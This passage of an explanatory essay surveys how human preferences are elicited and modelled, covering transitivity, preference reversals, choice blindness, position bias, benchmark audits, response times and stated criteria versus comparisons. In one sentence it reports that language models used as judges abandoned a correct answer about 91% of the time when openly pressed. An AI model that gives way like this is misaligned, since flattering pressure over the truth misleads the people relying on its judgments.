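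### Whether goodness depends on the comparison

Hume thought we need comparisons to *learn* how good something is. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), the philosopher Larry Temkin argues that how good something is may itself depend on what we compare it with. He contrasts the internal aspects view, on which an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, with the essentially comparative view, on which different features can matter in different comparisons.

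One of Temkin's main arguments starts with a long life that includes two years of torture. Most people would think it even worse to suffer slightly milder pain for several times as long. We can keep making the pain a little milder and much longer until we reach an extremely long life with one extra mosquito bite a month. If "better than" is transitive, the life with two years of torture must be better than the life with the mosquito bites, but almost everyone thinks it is worse.

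Temkin's explanation is that we trade intensity against duration when two pains are similar, but judge that no number of mosquito bites is as bad as torture. If that is correct, all the judgements could be true, and "better than" is not transitive. Then the editor's cycle among drafts D, E and F, where a different feature decides each pair, might contain no mistake.

Defenders of the internal view reply that one of the judgements must be false. If each outcome has a fixed degree of goodness, "better" means having more goodness, and no outcome can have more goodness than itself. Broome regards transitivity as part of the meaning of any comparative, whether "better" or "heavier". Our intuition about the mosquito bites may be unreliable because nobody can imagine so many years of them. The chain also breaks if some step leads to an outcome that is on a par with the previous one, and not worse.

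Choosing between these views means giving up either a strong intuition about torture or a strong intuition about "better". The choice matters less when we can measure how well each option serves a purpose. If each opening would lead to a certain number of falls, whatever the alternatives, then ranking openings by falls can't produce a cycle. Temkin's view is harder to rule out when we judge openings as prose. A model that gives each option a single score can represent only the internal view, while a model that scores each pair can represent either.

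### Preferences and the values behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the "preferentist" approach to AI, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values. They argue that a preference is too thin to represent values because it only ranks one option above another. Values such as health, humour and honesty are thick concepts, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

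On this account, people construct preferences from values in three stages. They evaluate the options by different standards, weigh the results as far as they can, and then decide. One editor may prefer the plain opening because it is clear, and another because it is honest. Both make the same choice between A and B, but they will disagree about a clear sentence that invents a dead child. To predict that disagreement, we need to know why each editor preferred the plain opening.

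Treating each value as a weighted feature would help, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it isn't enough. A weighted sum assumes that people can always trade their values off against each other, and many values aren't visible features of an option. To judge whether an answer is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the person asking was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that developers often treat judgments about a single norm, such as harmlessness, as overall preferences. They conclude that an AI assistant should follow standards that suit its role and are agreed on by the people it affects, rather than simply satisfy preferences.

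*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that choices reflect both values and other influences, such as addiction. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this by using only "laundered" preferences, with the biases removed. But to decide which preferences to remove, we need some idea of what is good for people, and the preferences themselves don't supply it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticizes current training methods for treating preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as uniform and unchanging.

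The best argument for using preferences doesn't depend on their being values. *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, argues that learning objectives from people's feedback is better than writing them by hand, because hand-written objectives tend to be proxies that diverge from what people want. Hume gives another reason with his observation that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but critics disagree when they judge particular works. An editor's verdicts on actual sentences can therefore show what they mean by "simple" when their own description doesn't.

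Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that we can infer values from decisions, and they recommend giving more weight to decisions that people made after longer deliberation. They object to treating a preference as the final authority. The textbook also leaves open when a system should defer to people's preferences and when it should override them. For the safety leaflet, at least, we can consult independent evidence. If a fair trial shows more falls with the plain opening, that outweighs the editor's 95 verdicts in its favour, however consistent they are.

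## How asking for a comparison shapes the answer

When we count the editor's 95 verdicts for the plain opening, we assume that the editor already preferred it and that our question only revealed this. If so, any sound method of elicitation (obtaining someone's verdicts) should give the same answer on average, though single verdicts vary a little. On the rival view, people often have no settled preference between two things they have just seen. They construct one when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different preference.

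Thurstone's model has a fixed scale and still predicts that answers will vary, so variation alone isn't evidence against the thermometer view. Answers count against that view only if a change of procedure shifts them in a predictable direction.

### Choosing and pricing

The classic example of such a shift comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They paired bets with about the same average payoff. One was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. First, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. These are the results for six pairs, with no real money involved:

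| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Could careless answers explain this? Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet with probability p, and make random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If a and b are the top row of the table and c and d the bottom row, the two mistake rates cancel out:

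p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The students' answers give 0.295, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. Even at the closest value, p = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but they were 42.5% and 3.1%.

In a further experiment with 66 students and 49 pairs, more students chose the safe bet when the long shot carried a larger loss, but their prices hardly changed. A relatively larger prize on the long shot led more students to price it higher, without affecting their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who price a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

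The effect persisted with higher stakes. When 14 students played for real money after careful instruction, 11 reversed at least once. The experimenter then interviewed 11 of the 14 and pressed them to resolve the inconsistency. Six soon changed an answer, three did so only after seeing how someone could take their winnings by trading the bets back and forth with them, and two refused. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same reversal among casino patrons.

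### Judging options together or alone

The students chose between two bets seen together but priced each one alone, so the tasks differed in both the kind of response and how the bets were presented. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separates these two differences. In that study, the kind of gamble people preferred depended on whether they judged the gambles together or alone, both when they chose and when they set prices.

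Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, had already found such reversals when the form of the answer stayed the same. He asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Students who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the intact one. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see both dictionaries can judge the number of entries by comparing them.

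Hsee then used this idea to predict a reversal. Another 112 students set salaries for two programmers. One candidate had excellent grades but had written only 10 programs in the required language, and the other had mediocre grades but had written 70. The students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than what the numbers of programs meant. As predicted, they offered more to the candidate with better grades when they judged each candidate alone, and more to the experienced one when they judged the two side by side. In 1999, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues reviewed many studies that found such reversals.

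In one case, comparing options clearly gave a better answer than judging them separately. Hsee (1998) found that people judging one dinner set at a time valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24. When people compared the sets side by side, they preferred the larger one.

The case is less clear for our editor, because tenants will see one leaflet with one opening. With two sentences side by side, the editor may prefer one because it is three words shorter, a difference no tenant would notice. Comparisons are good at showing which sentence has more of some quality, but judging each sentence on its own may better predict how much readers will care.

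### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice when their choice is switched. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and had detected at most 26% by the end of the interview that followed the experiment. When they missed a swap, their explanations were as detailed and confident as those for their real choices, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

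The effect also occurs with food and drink. In *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, supermarket shoppers compared two jams or two teas, then were asked to taste their choice again and explain it. When the sample they had chosen was secretly swapped for the other one, they noticed no more than a third of the time.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the same kind of test with the comparisons used to train reward models. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers. On four trials per person, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

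Participants may still have had good reasons for their original choices. The page showed one unfamiliar text without the other, so those who missed the swap may have forgotten which one they had picked. Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave justifications that fitted their original answer. Choice blindness is strong evidence against trusting the explanations people give afterwards, but much weaker evidence against trusting the choices themselves.

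Asking for a comparison may change later preferences, which is more troubling for the thermometer view. Wu cites experiments in which people came to favour the faces that a swap had given them. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through a wrong movement, and this also changed their later preferences. An editor who picks A by accident may therefore be a little more inclined to pick it next time.

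### The same question on ten days

If people constructed every preference from scratch, we might expect their answers to change from day to day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients recurred, with their sides and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in a harder one.

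In the harder study, participants gave their usual answer 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. The lowest possible figure is 50%. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will agree only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

People took longer over their unusual answers, so haste does not explain the instability. On one controversial pair, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average, and usual ones took 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that answers were less stable when the two patients' weighted totals were close, which is the pattern a fixed scale with random noise would produce.

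The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. For a simulated judge who never wavered, the figure was 89%, so roughly half of the disagreement came from having only 60 verdicts per model. The results may somewhat overstate how consistent people are, because some participants may have recognised the repeated pairs, and the results exclude 30 of the 82 recruits, who answered too few questions. Tastes may also be less stable than moral judgments about kidney allocation.

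These results suggest that both views are partly right. People seem to have clear preferences before anyone asks about them, and how they are asked matters most when the options are nearly balanced or a quality is hard to judge. But people may not feel that their preference is weak. The students who reversed between choosing and pricing had rated their preferences as just as strong as the other students had.

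### Comparisons and ratings

Researchers often favour comparisons because people use rating scales differently, so one editor's 7 may be another's 5. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) cites education research that found comparative assessments of students more reliable than individual ones. In the paper's own survey, five people judged paintings both ways. Comparisons took 10.7 seconds on average, against 27.3 for ratings, but people agreed with each other less on the comparisons.

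Five people making ten comparisons each can't settle the question. Agreement between people is also the wrong test for a personal taste, since two reliable editors may like different things. We would need to ask the same person twice by each method. Bethi and colleagues estimate that five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours, and that ten comparisons per painting would take 30. The time saving is smaller than it looks, because rating ten paintings implies an order for up to 45 pairs, while ten comparisons cover only ten.

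### Designing the form

Forcing people to choose hides a lot of information. Ties made up 31% of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, and without a tie button those voters would have had to pick a side for some reason other than preference. A single tie button still groups indifference, indecision and parity together. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't decide" separate some of these cases.

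An even split between A and B is also ambiguous. In Xing's model of a comparison,

log-odds of A over B = default + attention × [value of A − value of B]

where the default covers influences such as position and format. The log-odds can be near zero because the values are close or because hardly anyone noticed the difference. If one of two fluent leaflets sends tenants to the wrong light switch, most judges may miss it and the votes may split evenly. Collecting more votes is an expensive remedy. When differences are small, halving attention means that we need about four times as many verdicts to learn the same amount.

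Position is the easiest default to deal with. Wu recalls an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Suppose our editor leans towards the sentence on the left by 0.5 in log-odds, and A's real advantage over B is also 0.5. The editor then picks A 73% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. If A is always on the left, a model will estimate its advantage as 1, twice the true value. If we show the pair in both orders, the average of the two log-odds is A's real advantage, and half the difference between them is the editor's lean towards the left.

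How we word the criterion affects what we learn. In the paintings data that Bethi and colleagues used, five people had rated each picture for beauty and for liking. For abstract paintings, the predictions of a model trained on four people's ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the fifth person's ratings for beauty, but only 0.20 for liking. Asking what people like may therefore reveal more of their personal taste, and less of what they share, than asking what they find beautiful. To learn the editor's own taste, we should ask which sentence the editor would rather print.

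The choice of judges depends on the same aim. Learning what an editor prefers requires the editor's own choices, since a panel of experts can only show which opening experts favour. Language models used as judges may not stand by their choices. Wu told fifteen older models that they had chosen the opposite answer, and nine nearly always objected. But when Wu named the right answer and openly pressed the models to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

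Adaptive selection uses the verdicts so far to choose the most informative next pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the information in a verdict is proportional to P(A over B) × P(B over A), which is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair that goes one way 95% of the time. An adaptive system asks mostly about close pairs, which can save many questions. But people are least consistent on close pairs, and a pair that looks close may differ in a way nobody noticed. Xing points out that clever selection can't make up for poor attention. The fitted scores also depend on which pairs we ask about, so we should still draw some of them at random.

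### TasteBench

A recent pilot shows that a test of taste can go badly wrong when its designers neglect such details. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes TasteBench, which tests whether AI models can tell good work from bad in visual art and design, branding, books and technology. Three experts judged 250 pairs, and all agreed on 247. The researchers, who work at the company Chance AI, then audited their own test.

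The better item was in position A in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 95.6%. Some file names also contained words that gave away the intended winner, and a rule that used only those words scored 91.2%.

The researchers shuffled the sides before testing five AI models, so the models could not have succeeded by favouring one position. All five still scored 100% on branding, books and technology, probably because these pairs were too easy, since the experts had been unanimous on every one. The models differed only on the visual pairs, where they scored from 84% to 91%. Wu and colleagues rightly say that a category should be considered unmeasured rather than solved when every model gets full marks.

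If the experts saw the pairs in the original order, they could have noticed that A was nearly always better, which would make their unanimity less convincing. The researchers also required at least 60% of the experts to agree on each pair, but when three experts choose between two items, at least two always agree, so the rule could not exclude any pair. With a larger panel, it would exclude the contested pairs, which reveal differences in taste.

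Shuffling the sides and renaming the files would fix the first two faults. In a subset of 107 pairs, shuffling cut the share of winners in position A from 92% to 50%. Finding harder pairs takes more work. This pilot was small and is mainly useful as a warning. Before trusting a score, we should check what score someone could get by always picking the same side or by reading only the file names.

### What response times add

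A click on A looks the same whether the editor took two seconds or twenty. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The larger the difference between the scores, the faster the evidence builds up. One version of the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry, and also predicts the average time:

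| Score difference | Chance of picking A | Average time, if an even pair takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 6.0 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.3 |

Times are most useful where choices say least. Between a difference of 3 and one of 6, the chance of picking A hardly changes, but the time nearly halves. In the model's own units of time, we can recover the score difference directly:

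score difference = (share of verdicts for A − share for B) / (2 × average time)

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use this formula to adapt a model to new people. They prove that a simplified language model given only a new person's verdicts will stay wrong about some people, however many it is given, and that adding response times removes the error. The verdicts still contain the necessary information, because people in their theory follow Bradley-Terry and we could fit a new person's scores from scratch with enough varied verdicts. Response times let an existing model adapt without retraining.

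In simulations, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it slightly, from 93% to 91%, for people similar to them. Sun and colleagues also used real food choices by 42 people. With 16 example choices from people the model had not seen, adding response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71%. With four examples, the gain was only about two percentage points.

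Response times are harder to interpret when the choice is between sentences. The editor may be slow because the choice is close, because one sentence is long, or because something interrupted them. A difference that is hard to notice will also produce a slow answer, even if that difference matters a great deal.

### A protocol for the editor

Suppose we want to learn the editor's taste by asking for comparisons between 12 openings, first for a safety leaflet and then for a ghost story. Twelve openings form 66 pairs, so the two purposes require 132 verdicts. Repeating 40 of them on a later day brings the total to 172, or 43 in each of four sessions. At 15 seconds per verdict, a session takes about 11 minutes.

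1. Show the purpose, the intended readers and the question above every pair, for example "Which would you rather print as the opening of a safety leaflet for these tenants?" Otherwise the editor may judge clarity on one day and overall quality on the next.
2. Remove authors' names, draft numbers and file names, so that the editor can't favour a colleague or a file marked "final".
3. Put each sentence on the left half the time, and swap the sides when repeating a pair. This keeps a lean towards one side from looking like a preference.
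4. Offer four answers: left, right, "equally good" and "can't decide". This keeps arbitrary picks out of the data.
5. Ask about every pair. If there are too many sentences for that, draw at least half of the pairs at random and select the rest adaptively. Early mistakes then can't determine all the later questions, and we can still check for cycles.
6. Mix leaflets and ghost stories in every session, and hold the sessions at different times of day. This prevents us from mistaking the effect of tiredness for the effect of purpose.
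7. Record how long each answer takes, discard interrupted ones, and compare times only between pairs of similar length. This helps us avoid treating a slight preference as a strong one.
8. Ask for reasons on only a few pairs, straight after the verdict, with both sentences and the chosen answer still visible. The editor is then less likely to explain a choice they never made.
9. On another day, show some of the openings one at a time on a mock leaflet and ask how well each works. This reveals preferences that depend on seeing two sentences side by side.

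Choices the editor made in ordinary work would avoid the effects of a questionnaire, but we could not control the options or their order.

We can also use the repeated pairs to estimate how accurately any model could predict the editor's choices. Suppose the editor gives the same answer on 32 of the 40 repeats, or 80%. If the two answers to a pair are independent, the editor gives their usual answer at most about 89% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is roughly 0.8. This limit is approximate, since with only 40 repeats the 80% has a standard error of about 6 points. A model that correctly predicts 85% of the editor's new verdicts would be close to the limit.

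## Whether stated criteria can replace comparisons

The editor takes about 45 minutes to give 172 verdicts. In that time the editor could write a page of advice, such as "name the hazard first" and "no metaphors in leaflets". If the page predicted the editor's choices as well as the verdicts do, we could skip the comparisons. The page would also give the editor's reasons, which verdicts leave out. But it can only contain what the editor can put into words.

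### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't fully express, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can balance without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins later called this kind somatic tacit knowledge, because it comes from the body, and distinguished it from collective tacit knowledge. The collective kind belongs to a group whose norms change too often for anyone to write them down, so people learn it by taking part. An editor who senses that ghost story readers have tired of creaking doors may be drawing on it.

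Even when a group writes its rules down, people may need unwritten knowledge to apply them. In research by Daniel Ho, food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not. Two editors who promise to "be clear" may disagree for the same reason.

### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

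Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of what people prefer can be captured by written criteria. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts, 317 million judgements and 42 prediction tasks across code, mathematics, law, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. The researchers used records of past events, such as a conference accepting a paper, a jury awarding a prize or readers upvoting a story, instead of asking people to compare texts.

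For each task they built three predictors:

| Predictor | What it uses | Example for short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Checks that a computer can run | Paragraph structure and density of verbs |
| Written criteria | The programs, plus criteria in words that a language model applies | "No stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds" |
| Trained model | The text itself and the criteria scores | Any pattern it can learn from the text |

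All three learn from the recorded outcomes. Even the criteria depend on them, because automatic methods proposed many of the criteria after examining texts and their outcomes, and a model then learned how to combine the scores. "Articulable" here means that someone can put the preference into words after seeing many verdicts, not that the judges could have stated it beforehand.

The researchers scored each predictor by its AUC. If we pick one successful text and one unsuccessful text at random, the AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks the successful one higher. Guessing gives 0.5. The articulability gap is the trained model's AUC minus that of the written criteria, and the articulable share is:

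share = (AUC of written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the written criteria achieved about 57% of the trained model's improvement over chance (0.165/0.292).

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more than whole fields. The criteria missed more than a quarter of the predictable preference in some mathematics and code tasks, and none of it in experts' "best of" lists in fiction. They captured about 85% of it in upvotes on jokes, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

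The criteria can have a high share and still predict poorly. If the trained model scores 0.60 and the criteria score 0.59, the share is 90%, but both predict only slightly better than guessing.

Programs alone captured between 13% and 80% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. Spangher and colleagues call this part "verifiable", but of 940 measures, only 17 test whether something works, and all 17 are for code. Nearly all the others are surface statistics, such as length. In mathematics, checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the person who asked would accept.

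### Attempts to close the gap

The gap would mean little if the researchers had simply missed some good criteria. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that it would level off at 0.668. To estimate the value of criteria they hadn't found, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of that round's proposals were new, then

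value still to be found ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

The right-hand side is the sum Gμ + Gμ² + Gμ³ + …, which is what later rounds would add if each contributed μ times as much as the one before. If the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the remaining criteria would add at most 0.001. This assumes that searches find the most useful criteria first, so the remaining gain could exceed the bound if every search missed a valuable criterion. When the researchers stopped their searches early at 30 different points, the next gain stayed within the bound each time.

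Poorly worded criteria or a weak judge could also create a gap. Spangher and colleagues estimate that perfect wording would add at most 0.05 to the AUC on any task, and an ideal judge at most 0.031. They also tried other ways of combining the criteria, but none helped. When they isolated the part of the trained model's score that the criteria couldn't reproduce and added it to the criteria, the AUC for stories rose from 0.665 to 0.773, closing 85% of the gap.

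The trained model might instead have learned cues unrelated to quality, as with the file names in TasteBench. The researchers found such cues in captions from the *New Yorker*'s cartoon contest, which they left out of their main results. The magazine had tidied the finalists' punctuation but not the other entries', and a simple classifier picked out the finalists with an AUC of 0.996. After a first round of cleaning, the AUC fell to 0.730.

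They searched every task for such cues and removed or adjusted for those they found. For the Reddit stories, adjusting for more and more cues lowered the trained model's AUC from 0.79 towards an estimated floor of 0.73. If the criteria's AUC stayed at 0.665, the gap at that floor would be about half its original size, and the articulable share would rise from 57% to 72%. The gap for stories therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

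Hidden context is another possible cause. If horror readers and comedy readers want different things, one list of criteria may suit neither. The researchers fitted separate criteria for the subfields they could identify, but the gap for stories hardly changed. Differences between individual readers within a subfield could still contribute to it.

### What the criteria missed

Two people examined texts that scored high under the trained model but not under the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name but were hard to describe precisely enough for a language model to detect. Attempts to name what the criteria missed closed at most 0.025 of the gap.

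The gap affects which text a system would choose. When several texts competed, such as answers to the same question, Spangher and colleagues checked how often each predictor's favourite was the one people had actually chosen:

| Outcome | Extra correct picks by the trained model | Odds for the trained model when the two disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers | 17.1 points | 4.4 to 1 |
| Acceptance of papers | 10.9 points | 2.1 to 1 |
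| Accepted mathematics answers | 6.7 points | 1.4 to 1 |
| Story upvotes | 6.1 points | 1.5 to 1 |

The trained model did better than the stated criteria on 13 of 16 tasks. Even a small gap in AUC can matter when the candidates are close. For example, the gap was smaller for accepted mathematics answers than for votes on mathematics answers, but relying on the criteria lost more correct picks for accepted answers.

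The two predictors also ranked different stories highest when language models did the writing. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top story under the written criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. The trained model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue but a stronger voice. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22. Nobody asked readers which they preferred, so this shows only that optimising for the written criteria would lead to a different kind of story from optimising for the trained model.

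### Why the gap does not prove tacit knowledge

Polanyi's idea concerns what people can't put into words, but the researchers didn't ask the voters, editors or reviewers to put anything into words. Experts in each field didn't write criteria for the study either, although the researchers drew on a collection of 53,413 existing criteria from rubrics, professional guides and community rules. An experienced fiction editor might have written a better list. The gap measures what one method of finding and applying criteria missed, and Spangher and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that it measures tacit knowledge.

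A small gap doesn't rule out tacit knowledge either. One of the strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", which hardly explains what makes a joke funny. It works only because the language model applying it can already predict, to some extent, which jokes people share. Likewise, the instruction "make sure the rhythm holds" may be enough for a colleague who has worked with our editor for years but useless to a newcomer. Whether a criterion can replace verdicts therefore depends on who applies it.

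### A community's preference and one person's taste

The study is also mostly about groups. Only 16 million of the 317 million judgements are individual records, and most of the rest are totals of votes and other engagement. The study divides a preference into a verifiable part, an articulable part, the gap and a remainder, which includes both personal taste and noise. If our editor has an ear for rhythm that no other reader shares, this method treats it as noise.

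A group's preference can also be harder to describe than those of its members, because pooling hides opposite tastes, as it hid the editor's opposite preferences for leaflets and ghost stories. Acceptances and citations also depend on more than people's preferences. A paper may be cited because its topic is popular, so a judge trained on citations partly learns what attracts attention.

Community votes were the least articulable kind of outcome, and experts' selections were the most. Across 28 tasks, the gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46). This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but it could also be because large groups mix more tastes or because their members influence one another. In experiments the researchers cite, the same cultural works received different verdicts depending on what people knew about others' choices.

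### Descriptions of individual users

Collaborative filtering, the standard method in recommender systems, predicts what a user will like from the choices of users with similar histories. It needs no description of anyone's taste, but it has little data on new users.

In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared such interaction data with written profiles of users' preferences. Predictions from the profiles were substantially better for new users and remained competitive as users' histories grew. A language model could also reduce each profile to a short table of named features that kept most of its predictive value. Combining the interaction data, the profiles and the tables worked best.

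Written descriptions did better in these results than in the study of Reddit stories, but the two studies made different comparisons. Cruz and colleagues compared descriptions with collaborative filtering, which uses a record of which items people chose but no information about what the items are like. Spangher and colleagues compared criteria with a model that had access to every text. A description can easily outperform a list of titles and still miss something about the prose. Combining sources also worked well, which suggests that the users' histories contained information missing from their profiles.

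Earlier language models were worse at this task. *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?* (2023) found that models without special training only matched simple baselines, such as predicting an item's average rating, and did worse than recommenders trained on interaction data. The value of text also depends on how a system uses it. *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?* (2026) tested several ways of adding users' reviews to a conventional recommender and found that the reviews helped little. This is consistent with the results for profiles, because a conventional recommender may already have learned from ratings much of what the reviews contain.

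Descriptions can also express preferences that past behaviour doesn't show. Someone who wants to spend less time on celebrity gossip can say so, even if their clicks suggest the opposite. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets users steer a recommender with such requests. A description that predicts the next click badly may still be a better guide to what the person wants.

### Asking which features mattered

A single choice doesn't show which difference between the options decided it, so we can ask people for their reasons too. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks people which option they prefer, which option is better on each feature, and which features mattered. The researchers then assume that any feature a person didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice.

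If we assume that the features an editor doesn't mention didn't affect the choice, we can create extra data. Suppose the editor prefers sentence A to sentence B because A is clearer, and doesn't mention length. We can add a record in which the lengths are swapped and the editor still prefers the clearer sentence. If the sentences differ on five unmentioned features, swapping those features in every combination turns one comparison into 32.

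People may leave out features that matter when stating their criteria. Our editor may not mention honesty because both sentences are honest. If we concluded from this that honesty never matters, we would create false records in which the editor prefers a clear lie. Peng and colleagues avoid this by swapping only the values that the two options already have, so two honest sentences remain honest after any swap.

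In simulations with mushrooms that varied in six features, the method needed fewer comparisons than verdicts alone, especially when only one feature mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. Participants who described the important features as well as comparing every feature reported no more frustration than those who gave only verdicts. However, each group had only 12 people, and they judged the mushrooms by scoring rules the researchers gave them rather than by their own tastes. Reporting a rule you have just been given is much easier than working out why you like a sentence.

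### Correcting a model's reasons

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested people's own preferences. A language model first listed reasons for choosing various films, then condensed them into ten named features, such as emotional depth and action. The researchers did the same for moral dilemmas. About 450 people in each study made 20 choices. After each choice, some saw three preferences that the model had inferred, such as a love of emotional films. Of these people, some could only keep or remove each inference, while others could change its strength.

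| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named features instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Named features, plus keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Named features, plus changing their strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The figures are changes in accuracy on choices not used for fitting. The top row compares ten named features with ten random combinations of the text's numerical features, and the other rows show what people's corrections added to the named features. The largest gain, in the top row, came from knowing which kinds of differences people tend to care about, before anyone explained a choice. We use similar knowledge when we assume that a student chose a university for its small classes rather than its place in the alphabet.

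Corrections helped most after only a few choices. As the number of choices grew, the models with and without corrections converged. We would expect this if the corrections mostly contained information that more choices would eventually supply.

People also liked the corrected models more than the accuracy results justified. With films, keeping or removing inferences didn't detectably improve accuracy, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste. The choice-blindness experiments gave reason to expect this. We should test an editor's page of advice against new verdicts instead of asking whether it sounds right.

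### When to use descriptions and comparisons

A description is most efficient when we don't know which features matter. If any of ten features might matter, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and each choice between two options can at best halve the number that remain. We would need at least ten verdicts to find the right combination, while the editor could name the relevant features in a sentence. A description can also cover cases missing from the data, such as leaflets for tenants who are still learning English.

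People stating their criteria can also say how much something matters, which consistent verdicts don't reveal. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025), people described their tastes in possible roles, and a language model turned the descriptions into numerical utilities for assigning the roles. An editor could say how much worse a confusing leaflet is than a dull ghost story, but the numbers would still depend on how the language model interpreted the editor's words.

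Comparisons are better than stated criteria for finding out how someone trades one quality against another. An editor who says that clarity matters more than atmosphere hasn't said how much atmosphere they would give up for slightly more clarity, and editors who share a list of criteria may weight them differently. Their choices between closely matched sentences can narrow this down. These choices also reflect qualities that editors respond to but can't name.

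It makes sense to ask our editor for a page of advice before collecting verdicts. We can then set aside some verdicts and predict them from the page alone, from the remaining verdicts alone, and from both together. If the page alone predicts as well as both together, we can collect fewer comparisons next time. If it does worse, we can show the editor the pairs it predicted wrongly and ask what the page is missing. The editor may have forgotten to mention a dislike of semicolons, or may be unable to say what is wrong with a sentence. We need to test any rule the editor adds on new verdicts, because it may explain only the pairs that prompted it.

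## Transfer from one person to another

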